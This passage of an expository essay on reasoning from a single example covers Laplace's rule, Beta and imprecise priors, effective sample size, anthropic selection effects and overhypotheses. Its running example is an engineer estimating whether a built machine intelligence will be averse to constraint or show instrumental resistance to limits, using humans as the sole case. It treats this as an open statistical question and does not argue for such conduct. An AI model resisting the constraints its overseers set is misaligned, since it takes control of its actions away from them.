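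Haldane's prior is lopsided, since it gives "all" a good chance and "none" no chance. Wagenmakers and colleagues also discuss a version that gives "all" and "none" a probability of 1/4 each. The human example then rules out "none" and raises "all" from 1/4 to 1/2. But the probability that intelligences are all alike in this respect was 1/2 before we looked at humans and is still 1/2 afterwards. We can't learn from one case whether cases tend to agree, because we have nothing to compare it with. If we think they agree, our reasons must come from somewhere else. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan made this point in the nineteenth century. He said that someone who already believes that uniform laws govern a phenomenon can learn as much from the first instance as others learn from many.

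### How much the prior decides

We can use the Beta family of priors to see how much depends on the starting point. Each prior has two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, which act as counts of imaginary cases. Someone with the prior Beta(*a*, *b*) reasons as if she had already seen *a* intelligences with the trait and *b* without it. Her starting credence is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and after one real positive case it rises to (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1). Laplace's uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

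| Prior | What it amounts to | Credence before | Credence after one positive case | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Every fraction is equally likely | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | The trait is probably very common or very rare | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Beta(10, 10) | Roughly half of intelligences have the trait | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.1 |
| Beta(1, 9) | The trait is probably rare | 0.10 | 0.18 | 2 |

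The last column equals 1 + 1/*a*, so the fewer imaginary positive cases someone starts with, the more she learns from a real one.

The first three priors all start at one half, so when the engineer says "one half", she hasn't told us how she will respond to the human example. A single case makes her almost certain about the next one if *a* and *b* are equal and close to zero, but barely moves her from one half if they are equal and enormous. She needs a second number to say how closely she expects intelligences to resemble one another, and she can't get it from the human example.

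Beta(10, 10) seems hard to justify, since it suits someone who has already examined about twenty intelligences. The other priors don't seem hard to justify. Beta(0.5, 0.5) is a common default in statistics, and someone who thinks that traits like this depend on a few basic facts about how minds work might well choose it. Someone who thinks that the trait needs an unusual history might choose Beta(1, 9). After one case with the trait, these two people's estimates are far apart, at 0.75 and 0.18. If they could instead examine 100 unrelated intelligences and found the trait in 50, their estimates would be close, at 0.50 and 0.46.

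### Walley's range

The statistician Peter Walley developed the imprecise Dirichlet model for people who don't want to pick one of these priors. *Inferences from Multinomial Data* introduces it with the problem of predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag whose contents are completely unknown. The model uses a set of priors instead of a single one. For a yes-or-no trait, the set contains all the Beta priors in which *a* + *b* equals a fixed total, *T*.

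Before we see any cases, the credences in this set cover everything between 0 and 1. After one positive case, the lowest is 1/(1 + *T*), which comes from the prior with almost all its imaginary cases on the negative side, and the highest is still 1. With the usual choice of *T* = 2, the range is 1/3 to 1. If the next case were negative, the range would become 1/4 to 3/4. Ten positive cases and no negative ones would instead give 0.83 to 1.

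Unlike Laplace's rule, Walley's model gives the same answer however we divide up the options. If we list "averse", "indifferent" and "welcoming" and give each option one imaginary case, Laplace's rule puts the probability of aversion at 1/2 after the human example, instead of the 2/3 it gives with two options. If we then split aversion into mild and strong, the probability of aversion becomes 3/5. Walley's range is 1/3 to 1 in all three cases.

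The engineer's cheap safeguard was worth buying at any probability above 1/20, and this whole range is above that, so it is worth buying. The range still doesn't settle whether to buy the expensive one, which has a threshold of 1/2.

But the model can learn only because it starts with an assumption. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* explains that a user of the model is completely ignorant about the next outcome, but not about the underlying fractions, because fixing *T* rules out most priors. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) adds that some of the model's expectations are informative before any data arrive. With *T* = 2, for example, every prior in the set gives a probability of at most 1/3 that exactly one of two intelligences will have the trait. Someone who knew nothing about minds would have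 no grounds for that limit.

The choice of 2 is disputed. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which applies the model to equipment failures, concludes that *T* = 2 makes the model learn too fast when some kind of event has never occurred. We are in a similar position, because we have no example of an intelligence without the trait. With *T* = 10, the range after the human example would be 1/11 to 1.

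We have seen that a range containing every starting probability never narrows. Leaving out the extremes doesn't solve this if *T* can take any value, as Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. If we include every Beta prior with a starting credence between 0.1 and 0.9, whatever its total, the range widens after the human example. Priors with huge totals hardly move, while those with tiny totals jump almost to 1, so the range now runs from about 0.1 to almost 1. More data don't help. Even after a coin has landed heads 500 times and tails 500 times, some priors in such a set still give heads a probability of almost 0.9 on the next toss, and others barely more than 0.1.

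Earlier, the committee's range could move as a whole because all its members agreed on the likelihood ratio. Here they disagree about how much we can learn about one intelligence from another, so they also disagree about the ratio.

Joyce accepts this result for a coin we know nothing about. Vallinder quotes him as writing, "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance." Vallinder replies that the problem extends to almost everything. Someone who admits every prior compatible with her evidence must begin with the widest possible range for nearly every claim, and later evidence will not narrow it. He concludes that people who use imprecise credences have to choose their starting set partly for themselves. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, looks for a solution in rules that apply to the set as a whole. Fixing *T*, as Walley does, also works, but then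 whoever fixes it determines the speed of learning.

### Intervals from a single measurement

Some statistical methods seem to get more information from one observation, and without a prior. A 90% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 90% of the time. Abbott and Rosenblatt published one based on a single measurement in the early 1960s, as Portnoy and DasGupta (2022) recount in *Valid confidence intervals for μ,σ when there is only one observation available*. Many people assume this is impossible because one measurement doesn't show how widely measurements vary.

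The analyst chooses a guess, *g*, before taking the measurement, *x*. She then reports the interval *x* ± *t*|*x* − *g*|, where |*x* − *g*| is the distance between the measurement and the guess. The interval misses the true centre only if *x* lands much closer to the guess than to the centre, and she can make this as unlikely as she wants by increasing *t*. Rodríguez's *Confidence Intervals From One Observation* gives the values of *t*. For 90% confidence, *t* = 5 is enough if the measurements follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If we know only that their distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the interval misses the centre with probability at most 1/(*t* + 1), so *t* = 9 gives 90% confidence and *t* = 19 gives 95%.

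These intervals are very wide. Suppose a psychological scale gave positive scores for aversion to constraint and negative scores for liking it, and one randomly chosen intelligence scored 10. With a guess of 0, the 90% interval for the average intelligence is −40 to 60 if scores are normally distributed, and −80 to 100 if we assume only symmetry and a single peak. On the weaker assumption, the 95% interval is −180 to 200. We wouldn't know whether the average intelligence liked or disliked constraint. Whenever *t* is at least 1, the interval contains the guess, so we can never reject the guess from one measurement. The interval is shortest on average when the guess is right, which Rodríguez says "looks like Bayesianism sneaking in".

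Later work relaxed the assumptions or shortened the intervals. Edelman (1990), in *A Confidence Interval for the Center of an Unknown Unimodal Distribution*, gave a simple proof that one measurement yields a confidence interval for the peak of any single-peaked distribution. In 2001, Wall, Boen and Tweedie refined the one-measurement interval for normally distributed data. They showed that the same approach can give a shorter interval than the standard one when there are two measurements, but found no improvement with three or more. Portnoy and DasGupta call the results for a single quantity "mainly an intriguing curiosity".

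The method doesn't work for a yes-or-no trait, such as being averse to constraint, because it uses the distance between the measurement and the guess, which requires a quantity that varies continuously around a centre. We can still calculate a confidence interval for the fraction of intelligences that have the trait. If the fraction were below 5%, a randomly chosen intelligence would have the trait less than 5% of the time. So, with 95% confidence, the fraction is between 5% and 100%. This adds little to the fact that the trait is possible, and even the 5% bound assumes that humans are a random draw from all intelligences.

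### Exchangeability

Laplace's rule, the Beta priors and Walley's model all assume that the cases are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable for someone if reordering them doesn't change the probability she gives to any pattern of results. For the engineer, this means that before she knew anything about either mind, she thought "humans have the trait and the machine doesn't" exactly as likely as "the machine has the trait and humans don't".

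Zabell explains the assumption with urns. If a sequence of yes-or-no cases is exchangeable, we can treat it as draws from a single urn whose contents we don't know. We learn something about the next ball from the one we observe because both come from the same urn.

Humans and machines differ in ways that might matter here. Evolution produced one and engineers build the other. If we thought that they came from two unrelated urns, the human example would tell us nothing about the machine, and the engineer would stay at 1/2. If she gives a probability *q* to a single shared urn, and uses a uniform prior for each urn, her credence after the human example is:

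*q* × 2/3 + (1 − *q*) × 1/2

The probability is 0.58 when *q* = 0.5 and 0.52 when *q* = 0.1. So she can get at most 2/3 from a uniform prior, and only if she is certain that humans and the machine belong together.

Exchangeability also requires that how we found our example didn't favour one result. Broad raised this worry about ravens, since people see only the ravens in their own neighbourhood. The worry is more serious when humans are the example, because we are also the ones examining it.

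### Eight billion related cases

If we count all eight billion people as separate cases in Laplace's rule, the chance that the next mind lacks a trait they all share is about one in eight billion.

But people share their ancestors, so they aren't independent draws from the class of intelligences. To see how much they really count for, imagine that each case gives a number, 1 if it has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and that we use the average to estimate the fraction for the whole class. If each number has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent cases has variance *v*/*n*. Now suppose that every pair of cases has a correlation of *r*. The variance of the sum is then *nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*, and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

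(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

An average of *k* independent cases would have this variance if

*k* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This number, *k*, is the effective sample size. For eight billion people, it depends almost entirely on the correlation:

| Correlation between two people (*r*) | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion |
| 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 |
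| 0.99 | 1.01 |

For large *n* the formula is close to 1/*r*, so adding more people makes almost no difference unless *r* is tiny.

The correlation here measures how much more alike two humans are than two intelligences picked from the whole class. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the members have the trait in half of all kinds of intelligence, and only 5% do in the other half. Two members of the same kind then have a correlation of 0.81, and the eight billion people count as about 1.2 independent cases. So even if people differ quite a lot from one another, observing more of them adds very little evidence about the whole class.

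Surveying a few thousand people chosen at random would give us a good estimate of what share of humans is averse to constraint. It would also make us surer that humanity, our one example, has the trait. But the engineer would learn more about minds in general from one intelligence unrelated to us than from billions of additional people. Under Laplace's rule with a single shared urn, finding the trait in that intelligence would raise her credence from 2/3 to 3/4, and finding it absent would return her credence to 1/2.

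## The example is also the observer

The engineer's 2/3 is justified only if humans got into her sample by chance, as they would have if she had picked an intelligence at random from a list of all of them. But she is using humans because she is one, and only a species that thinks about minds can ask what minds are like. Even if intelligences that never ask were a thousand times more common than ours, none of them would be the first example anyone reasons from. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the way we get evidence limits what we could have observed.

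### Evidence that was bound to turn up

Suppose a polling company calls people and asks whether they own a phone. Everyone who answers will say yes, whether 99% of the population has phones or only 5% does. The answers have a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they don't change the odds. The same is true of any observation guaranteed under both hypotheses.

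*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) applies this to the evolution of human intelligence. It compares the hypothesis that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 of them. On either hypothesis, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that evolution produced it. The statistician Brendon Brewer observes in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) that if only one planet had intelligent life, we would find ourselves on it.

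The ratio is 1 only if the universe is big enough for observers to arise somewhere. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives the probability of at least one observer as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of suitable sites and *p* is the chance that observers arise at each. With a million sites, this probability is almost exactly 1 if *p* is 1 in 100, 0.63 if *p* is 1 in a million, and 0.001 if *p* is 1 in a billion. So our existence is strong evidence against values of *p* far below 1/*N*, but it hardly helps us distinguish between higher values.

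Some philosophers think that our existence is much better evidence than this. The dispute is between two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class. The self-indication assumption adds that, other things equal, your existence favours hypotheses on which there are many observers.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of them. Before you learn your room number, self-sampling makes heads and tails equally likely, while adding self-indication makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, self-sampling alone gives heads a probability of 100/101, while self-sampling with self-indication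 makes heads and tails equally likely.

Applied to evolution, self-indication makes easy intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as hard intelligence, because easy intelligence would produce that many times more planets with observers like us. Almost no evidence could outweigh this. Brewer and colleagues regard conclusions of this kind as a reason to reject the rule, and the origin-of-life analyses below don't use it.

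### How late we arrived

Even if our existence is uninformative, its timing may tell us something. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) argued from the coincidence that humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, while the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion years. The first time depends on biology and the second on nuclear physics, so we have no obvious reason to expect them to be within a factor of two of each other.

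Carter considered how long evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers. If it needs much less time than the Sun allows, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it needs about the same time, the match is an unexplained coincidence. If it needs far longer, most planets run out of time, and the few that produce observers often do so well into the time available. Carter chose the last explanation and concluded that observers like us are rare.

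Carter thought that a few "hard steps" caused the delay, each unlikely to happen within the life of a planet. If intelligence needs *n* such steps in order, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Among the planets that succeed before a deadline *T*, the share that have finished by *t* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*, and the average finishing time is *nT*/(*n* + 1). That is halfway to the deadline for one step, two-thirds of the way for two and four-fifths for four. Since we seemed to have arrived about halfway, he settled on one or two steps.

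Later climate models gave the Earth's biosphere only another 1 to 1.9 billion years, so we arrived 70–80% of the way through. That timing fits a larger number of steps, and Carter revised his count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). But the number can't be very large. With seven steps and 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished as early as we did.

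We can't tell from the record how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom quote a comparison by the economist Robin Hanson, in which a burglar has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the burglars who succeed. In the successful attempts, locks that would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average each take roughly a quarter of an hour, and so would a lock that takes a million years on average.

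### How early life started

Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the first oceans, but this may be weak evidence that life starts easily. If evolution needs billions of years to produce intelligent observers, they will only live on planets where life started early, even if life rarely starts at all.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how much evidence is left after allowing for this. They assume that on a suitable young planet life has a constant chance per unit of time, λ, of getting started. Let *a* be the time within which life appeared on Earth, and *b* the latest it could have appeared and still left enough time for us to evolve. Given that life started in time for us, the probability that it started as early as it did is

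(1 − e^(−λ*a*)) / (1 − e^(−λ*b*))

If λ is very large, this is close to 1. If λ is very small, it is close to *a*/*b*, because a single lucky event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the available time. The likelihood ratio for "life starts easily" against "life hardly ever starts" is therefore about *b*/*a*.

In their optimistic case, life took at most 0.2 billion years and had 3 billion available, so the ratio of available time to time taken is 15. In their conservative cases, life took 0.8 billion of the 0.9 billion years available, so the ratio is 1.1. The ratio would be 300 if life took 10 million years, but they stress that there is no direct evidence that it did.

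The choice of prior also has a large effect, and it raises the same problem as the cube factory. Spreading belief evenly over λ makes life almost certainly common, while spreading it evenly over the average waiting time, 1/λ, makes life almost certainly rare. In both cases the evidence hardly matters. Spiegel and Turner prefer to spread belief evenly over the order of magnitude of λ. With a range from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years and the optimistic dates, this still leaves a 12% chance that λ is below 1 per billion years. Extending the range downwards increases that chance.

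Spiegel and Turner assume a value for the time that evolution needs. The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treats it as a second unknown and finds the lowest odds for easy life across all its possible values. The odds are lowest when intelligence evolves very slowly, and in that case we can derive his formula by comparing areas.

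Let *T* be the length of time the Earth is habitable, and *L* the time by which the first traces of life appear. If life and intelligence are both slow, every pair of waiting times that adds up to less than *T* is equally likely. These pairs fill a triangle with area *T*²/2. The pairs that match Earth's history fill a square with area *L*², since each waiting time is uncertain by *L*, so the probability of our history is 2*L*²/*T*². If life starts almost at once and only intelligence is slow, the probability is *L*/*T*. Dividing the second probability by the first gives odds of *T*/(2*L*) in favour of a fast start.

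Kipping takes *T* to be 5.304 billion years, from the first evidence of oceans to the predicted end of plant life. Undisputed microfossils put *L* at 0.939 billion years, which gives odds of at least 2.8 to 1. Disputed traces of carbon in older crystals put *L* at 0.304 billion years and raise the odds to 8.7 to 1. He also finds weak odds, 3 to 2, that intelligence would rarely evolve again if we reran Earth's history.

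Five years later, *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) used a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. This reduces *L* to about 0.2 and gives odds of 13 to 1, above the 10 to 1 that statisticians often require for "strong evidence". The odds stay at or above 10 to 1 for any lifespan of the biosphere, even if an unknown civilisation had already existed 535 million years ago. Kipping warns that the new date may be wrong, and that planets like the early Earth could be rare.

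Even if the date is right, 13 is a likelihood ratio and has to be combined with a prior. Someone who initially thought a slow start 1,000 times as likely as a fast one should still think it about 77 times as likely. The ratio also can't distinguish "rare" from "almost never", because the probability of an early start levels off at low values of λ instead of falling to zero. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life's early start doesn't rule out the pessimistic possibilities.

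### Steps that seem to have happened only once

Carter's argument works only if nothing else delayed us. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that conditions on Earth did. For example, the early atmosphere had almost no oxygen, so animals like us could not have lived in it. If each major step in our evolution was impossible until the planet changed and fairly likely afterwards, humans would have appeared late without needing luck.

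Supporters of the hard-steps model point out that the usual candidates (the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans) each seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give other explanations for this. The first organisms with a new ability may occupy all the available space and outcompete any later arrivals. They may also destroy the conditions that made the step possible, as oxygen-releasing organisms destroyed the chemistry in which life began.

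The step may also have happened several times and left only one set of survivors. Plants and algae get their ability to photosynthesise from bacteria that an ancestor absorbed over a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had died out in the distant past, we would probably never have discovered them.

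The alternative that Mills and colleagues propose weakens the evidence for the hard-steps model, because we would expect to see a single surviving origin on either account. They don't claim to have refuted the model. The dispute is part of a wider one in biology about whether the single history of life on Earth can support general laws.

### Intelligence outside our own ancestry

Shulman and Bostrom examine an argument for the feasibility of human-level AI, which holds that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers probably can too. The argument works only if intelligence was fairly easy to evolve, and our own existence can't show that it was. They look instead for evidence that we weren't bound to find just by existing.

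One of their examples is echolocation, the ability of bats to find their way by sound. Observers can exist on a planet without echolocating animals. Suppose we are undecided whether echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1.

The same reasoning applies to intelligence in animals that aren't our ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities separately from us. Our existence didn't require any of this, so it is evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck.

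This evidence has limits. The common ancestor already had neurons, which may have been very hard to evolve, and an octopus's brain may work in a way that could never be scaled up to human level. No other animal has reached that level, although humans may have prevented it by driving rivals extinct. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under self-sampling, the record gives the argument for AI moderate support at best. Under self-indication the support is very strong, but little of it comes from biology.

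### Typical observers and typical species

People often fill the gap left by selection effects with the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that our own case is typical unless we have evidence otherwise. Schwitzgebel and Pober's "Copernican" argument about alien consciousness relies on a related idea. But a typical individual usually doesn't belong to a typical group. Suppose one civilisation has 10 billion members and nine others have 100 million each. About 92% of individuals belong to the big civilisation, even though most civilisations are small.

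In *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets*, the cosmologist Fergus Simpson (2015) uses this to draw conclusions about aliens from humans alone. He compares our situation to a single throw of a die loaded towards higher numbers. After one throw, we can guess that most of the other faces have lower numbers than the one we saw. If larger planets have larger populations, most observers will live on unusually large planets, and we should expect the Earth to be one of them. Assuming that average population density doesn't depend on planet size, Simpson infers with 95% confidence that a randomly chosen inhabited planet has a radius less than 1.2 times the Earth's.

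The bias goes the other way for body size. Larger animals on Earth have lower population densities and longer lives, so a habitat supports fewer of them over any given period. Simpson estimates that the number of individuals is inversely proportional to body mass. Most observers should therefore belong to unusually small species. Starting from a human mass of 70 kg, he estimates that the median intelligent species weighs 314 kg, about as much as a polar bear, with a 95% lower bound of 25 kg.

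Simpson complains in the paper that the astrophysics section of a preprint server refused to list it for several months. A weakness of the body-mass estimate is that it depends heavily on how much species are assumed to vary in mass. If masses follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with standard deviation σ, and we are in the middle of the distribution of observers, the median species weighs 70 × e^(σ²) kg. That is 90 kg if σ = 0.5, the figure for great apes, but 190 kg if σ = 1 and 664 kg if σ = 1.5. Simpson allowed values from 0.5 to 3, and nobody has data on which is right. The rule about population density also comes from animals that don't farm, and he concedes that technology could change the result in either direction.

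The method can also mislead the people who use it. Brewer and colleagues imagine someone from Monaco who knows nothing about countries' populations. Reasoning correctly from her birthplace, she would give a probability of 3/4 to Monaco having more people than the United States. They reply that any statistical method misleads some people who happen to get unusual data. That is a fair defence of the method, but we can't check whether the human example is also unusual.

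### What selection does to aversion to constraint

A species has to be intelligent to ask about minds, but it doesn't obviously have to dislike constraint. If that dislike, like echolocation, doesn't help a species reach the point of asking, then finding it in humans is evidence about how common it is among minds. If it does help, we should have expected to find it in ourselves even if it is rare elsewhere.

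Suppose that a fraction *f* of intelligences have the trait, and that they produce *k* times as many askers, on average, as those without it. More of these species might come to ask such questions, or each might have more members. *Bayesian evidence for the prevalence of waterworlds* (2016) combines the same two effects for habitable land, which makes an intelligent species more likely to appear and gives it more room to multiply. A randomly chosen asker then has the trait with probability

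*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

The table shows what the engineer can learn from finding that humans have the trait. The middle column compares the hypothesis that 90% of intelligences have it with the hypothesis that 10% do. The last column starts from her uniform prior over *f*.

| Askers produced with the trait, relative to without it (*k*) | Likelihood ratio, 90% against 10% | Credence that the next mind has the trait |
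|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 41 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.51 |
| Only species with the trait ask | 1 | 0.50 |

Laplace's 2/3 is therefore correct only if the trait doesn't affect whether a mind comes to ask the question. If the trait makes asking more likely, the credence falls back towards 1/2. If it makes asking less likely, our having it is stronger evidence than Laplace's rule implies.

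Nobody has measured *k*. For aversion to constraint for its own sake, it could plausibly be above or below 1. People who resent limits may be more inclined to question what they are told, but science depends on long training and large, orderly societies, which are easier to sustain among people who put up with rules. For instrumental resistance, *k* is probably large, since a species that gave up whenever something blocked its goals would be unlikely to develop science. The human example is therefore weaker evidence about how common instrumental resistance is than about how common aversion to constraint is.

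The self-indication assumption would remove this discount. It weights each hypothesis by the number of observers in our position, which is proportional to *f* for any *k* if the total number of intelligences is fixed. The engineer would then get 2/3 in every row. But if she adopted the assumption, she would also have to accept that her own existence makes easy intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as hard intelligence.

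She would do better to look for the trait in animals outside our ancestry. Humans could have evolved and asked their questions whether or not octopuses mind being shut in a tank, so evidence from octopuses doesn't need the same correction.

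## When one example is enough to generalise

Laplace's rule raises the engineer's probability from 1/2 to 2/3 after one positive case, and selection effects may lower it back towards 1/2. Yet in everyday life, people often become almost certain after a single case, and they are often right to. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough when thousands prove so little in other cases, and wrote that anyone who could answer "knows more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients". When a chemist we trust reports the properties of a newly discovered substance, we expect every other sample to have them too. But Mill thought that one reliable witness who had caught a grey crow would outweigh all the evidence that crows are black, even though people had seen countless crows and every one had been black.

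Mill gave part of the answer himself. Europeans believed that all swans were white until they found black ones. They also believed that nobody's head grows beneath the shoulders, although the Roman writer Pliny had reported such people. Both beliefs rested on many cases without a confirmed exception, but Mill thought the second much safer because animals vary more in colour than in the general layout of their bodies. We know this from seeing many kinds of animal, so we can use past experience to judge how far to trust a new generalisation.

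### A film that somebody else has seen

Brian Weatherson's *Induction on a Single Case* (2004) gives an everyday example. A friend sees a new film on Thursday night. You plan to see it on Friday, but at lunchtime that day she tells you how it ends. Most people would be annoyed because they now know the ending, yet their only evidence is one report of one screening. It doesn't follow logically that the film will end the same way on Friday, since some films, such as *28 Days Later*, have more than one ending. Anyone who complains about the spoiler is accepting an inference from a single case.

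An obvious objection is that one report of a film's ending is enough only because we already know of many films that ended the same way at every screening. Weatherson grants this, but he isn't sure that it weakens his example much, since all inductive arguments rely on unstated facts. If a dog was dead yesterday, we conclude that it's dead today without first stating that dead things stay dead, and if we had to list every such fact, our arguments would hardly ever end. Whether the film is "really" a single case strikes him as a stale question about terminology.

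He is right that we can't dismiss an inference just because it starts from one case, though he admits that some such inferences are foolish, such as expecting Al Gore to get the most votes in the next presidential election because he did in the last. The film differs from the election because we already know how films work. As a reader replied under the post, nobody would make the inference if this were the first film they had reasoned from. Someone who had only seen improvised theatre might well expect a different ending on Friday. We are in a similar position with minds, because humans are the first example we have seen.

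### Birds, people and metal on an unfamiliar island

People do seem to use background knowledge like this when they generalise. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) asked 46 psychology students to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. The explorer comes across a blue bird called a shreeble, which nests in a eucalyptus tree; an obese, brown-skinned man from a tribe called the Barratos; and a rare element called floridium, which burns with a green flame and conducts electricity.

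For each of the six properties, the students estimated what percentage of all shreebles, male Barratos or floridium samples on the island would have it. Some students read about one example of each, others about three or twenty, and every example had the property.

After a single sample of floridium, the students' most common estimate for both of its properties was 100%. The same was true of the tribe's skin colour after one man. For the other three properties, including the birds' blue colour, the students gave lower estimates even when all 20 examples agreed.

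The students also gave reasons for their estimates. The table shows how many students said that the kind is uniform in the property being estimated and how many said that it varies, with each group's average estimate across all three sample sizes. The remaining students gave other reasons, many of which just restated the example.

| Property | Said the kind is uniform (average estimate) | Said it varies (average estimate) |
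|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 students (98%) | 8 students (82%) |
| Floridium burns green | 31 (97%) | 6 (82%) |
| Barratos are brown-skinned | 31 (98%) | 8 (80%) |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 8 (96%) | 19 (78%) |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 (95%) | 22 (75%) |
| Barratos are obese | 5 (79%) | 31 (53%) |

The number of examples clearly affected only the estimates for obesity. Ten students complained that a sample was too small, and nine of them said this about one or more of the three properties in the lower half of the table.

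Nisbett and colleagues take this as a large part of the answer to Mill's question. One case is enough if we already believe that the kind is uniform in that respect. If we believe that it varies, even a great many cases may not be enough. This does not show that the beliefs are true. The students had never met a Barratos, and those who expected the whole tribe to have the same skin colour were relying on what they believed about other tribes.

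### Bags of marbles

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman named such beliefs overhypotheses. An overhypothesis is a belief about how uniform the members of a kind are in some respect. Suppose we empty several bags of marbles from a stack and find that some hold only black marbles and the others only white. If we then draw one black marble from a new bag, we can be fairly sure that the rest of that bag is black. We could conclude little from that marble alone, but the earlier bags support the overhypothesis that each bag in the stack holds marbles of a single colour.

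*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) explains how someone could learn an overhypothesis from experience. The model describes the whole stack of bags by β, the average share of black marbles across the bags, and α, a measure of how mixed the individual bags are. If α is close to 0, almost every bag is nearly all black or nearly all white, while a large α means that every bag holds roughly the same mixture as the whole stack.

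Before we draw anything from a new bag, the probability of black is β. After one black marble, the probability that the next marble from that bag is also black is

(αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

This is the Beta prior again, with α as the total number of imaginary cases and αβ as the number of black ones. We can also read the formula as a weighted average, in which the marble we drew has weight 1/(α + 1) and the average for the stack has weight α/(α + 1).

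Suppose half of all the marbles are black, so β is 0.5. If α is 0.1, the probability is 1.05/1.1, or 0.95. If α is 2, it is Laplace's 2/3, and if α is 20, it is 11/21, or 0.52. As with the earlier priors, how much we learn from one case depends on where we start, but here the starting point is a fact about how mixed the bags are.

After *n* black marbles in a row, the formula becomes (αβ + *n*)/(α + *n*):

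| How mixed the bags are (α) | After 1 black marble | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

One marble when α is 0.1 is worth exactly as much as 20 marbles when α is 2.

We can learn α by comparing marbles from the same bag. With β at 0.5, two marbles from one bag match with probability 0.95 if α is 0.1 and 0.52 if α is 20. Each matching pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower value by about 1.8, and each mismatched pair divides them by about 10. If we draw a pair from each of ten bags and every pair matches, those odds increase by a factor of about 400.

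Kemp and colleagues tried their model on a version of the island problem. They gave it data on 20 imaginary tribes, with 20 members from each. Everyone in a tribe had the same skin colour, brown in half the tribes and white in the rest, while the rate of obesity within a tribe was between 10% and 40%. They then showed the model one obese, brown-skinned member of a new tribe. It estimated that 99% of the tribe were brown-skinned, but it needed many more examples before it concluded that most of them were obese. A version that couldn't learn from the earlier tribes estimated 75% for both properties. The full model's answers resemble the students', though Kemp and colleagues chose the 20 tribes themselves. Experience of this kind would therefore justify the students' answers, but the result doesn't establish whether the students had it.

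Young children can learn an overhypothesis from very few examples. In an experiment that Kemp and colleagues discuss, Smith and her co-workers spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds made-up names for four kinds of object, using two examples of each that had the same shape but different colours, textures and sizes. Afterwards the children saw one object of a new kind and chose which of three others belonged with it. Children of that age don't normally match new objects by shape, but these children picked the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a second experiment, when guessing would give 33%.

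Another group of children handled the same objects without hearing names for them, and they didn't extend the lesson to new kinds, though the model had predicted that they would. Kemp and colleagues suggest that these children may not have realised that the two objects in each pair belonged together. If so, we can learn how uniform kinds are only when we know which things belong to the same kind.

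### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, gives a more radical answer to the same question. He compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Chemists rely on inferences like the first after measuring a few samples, but the second is very weak. They differ because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

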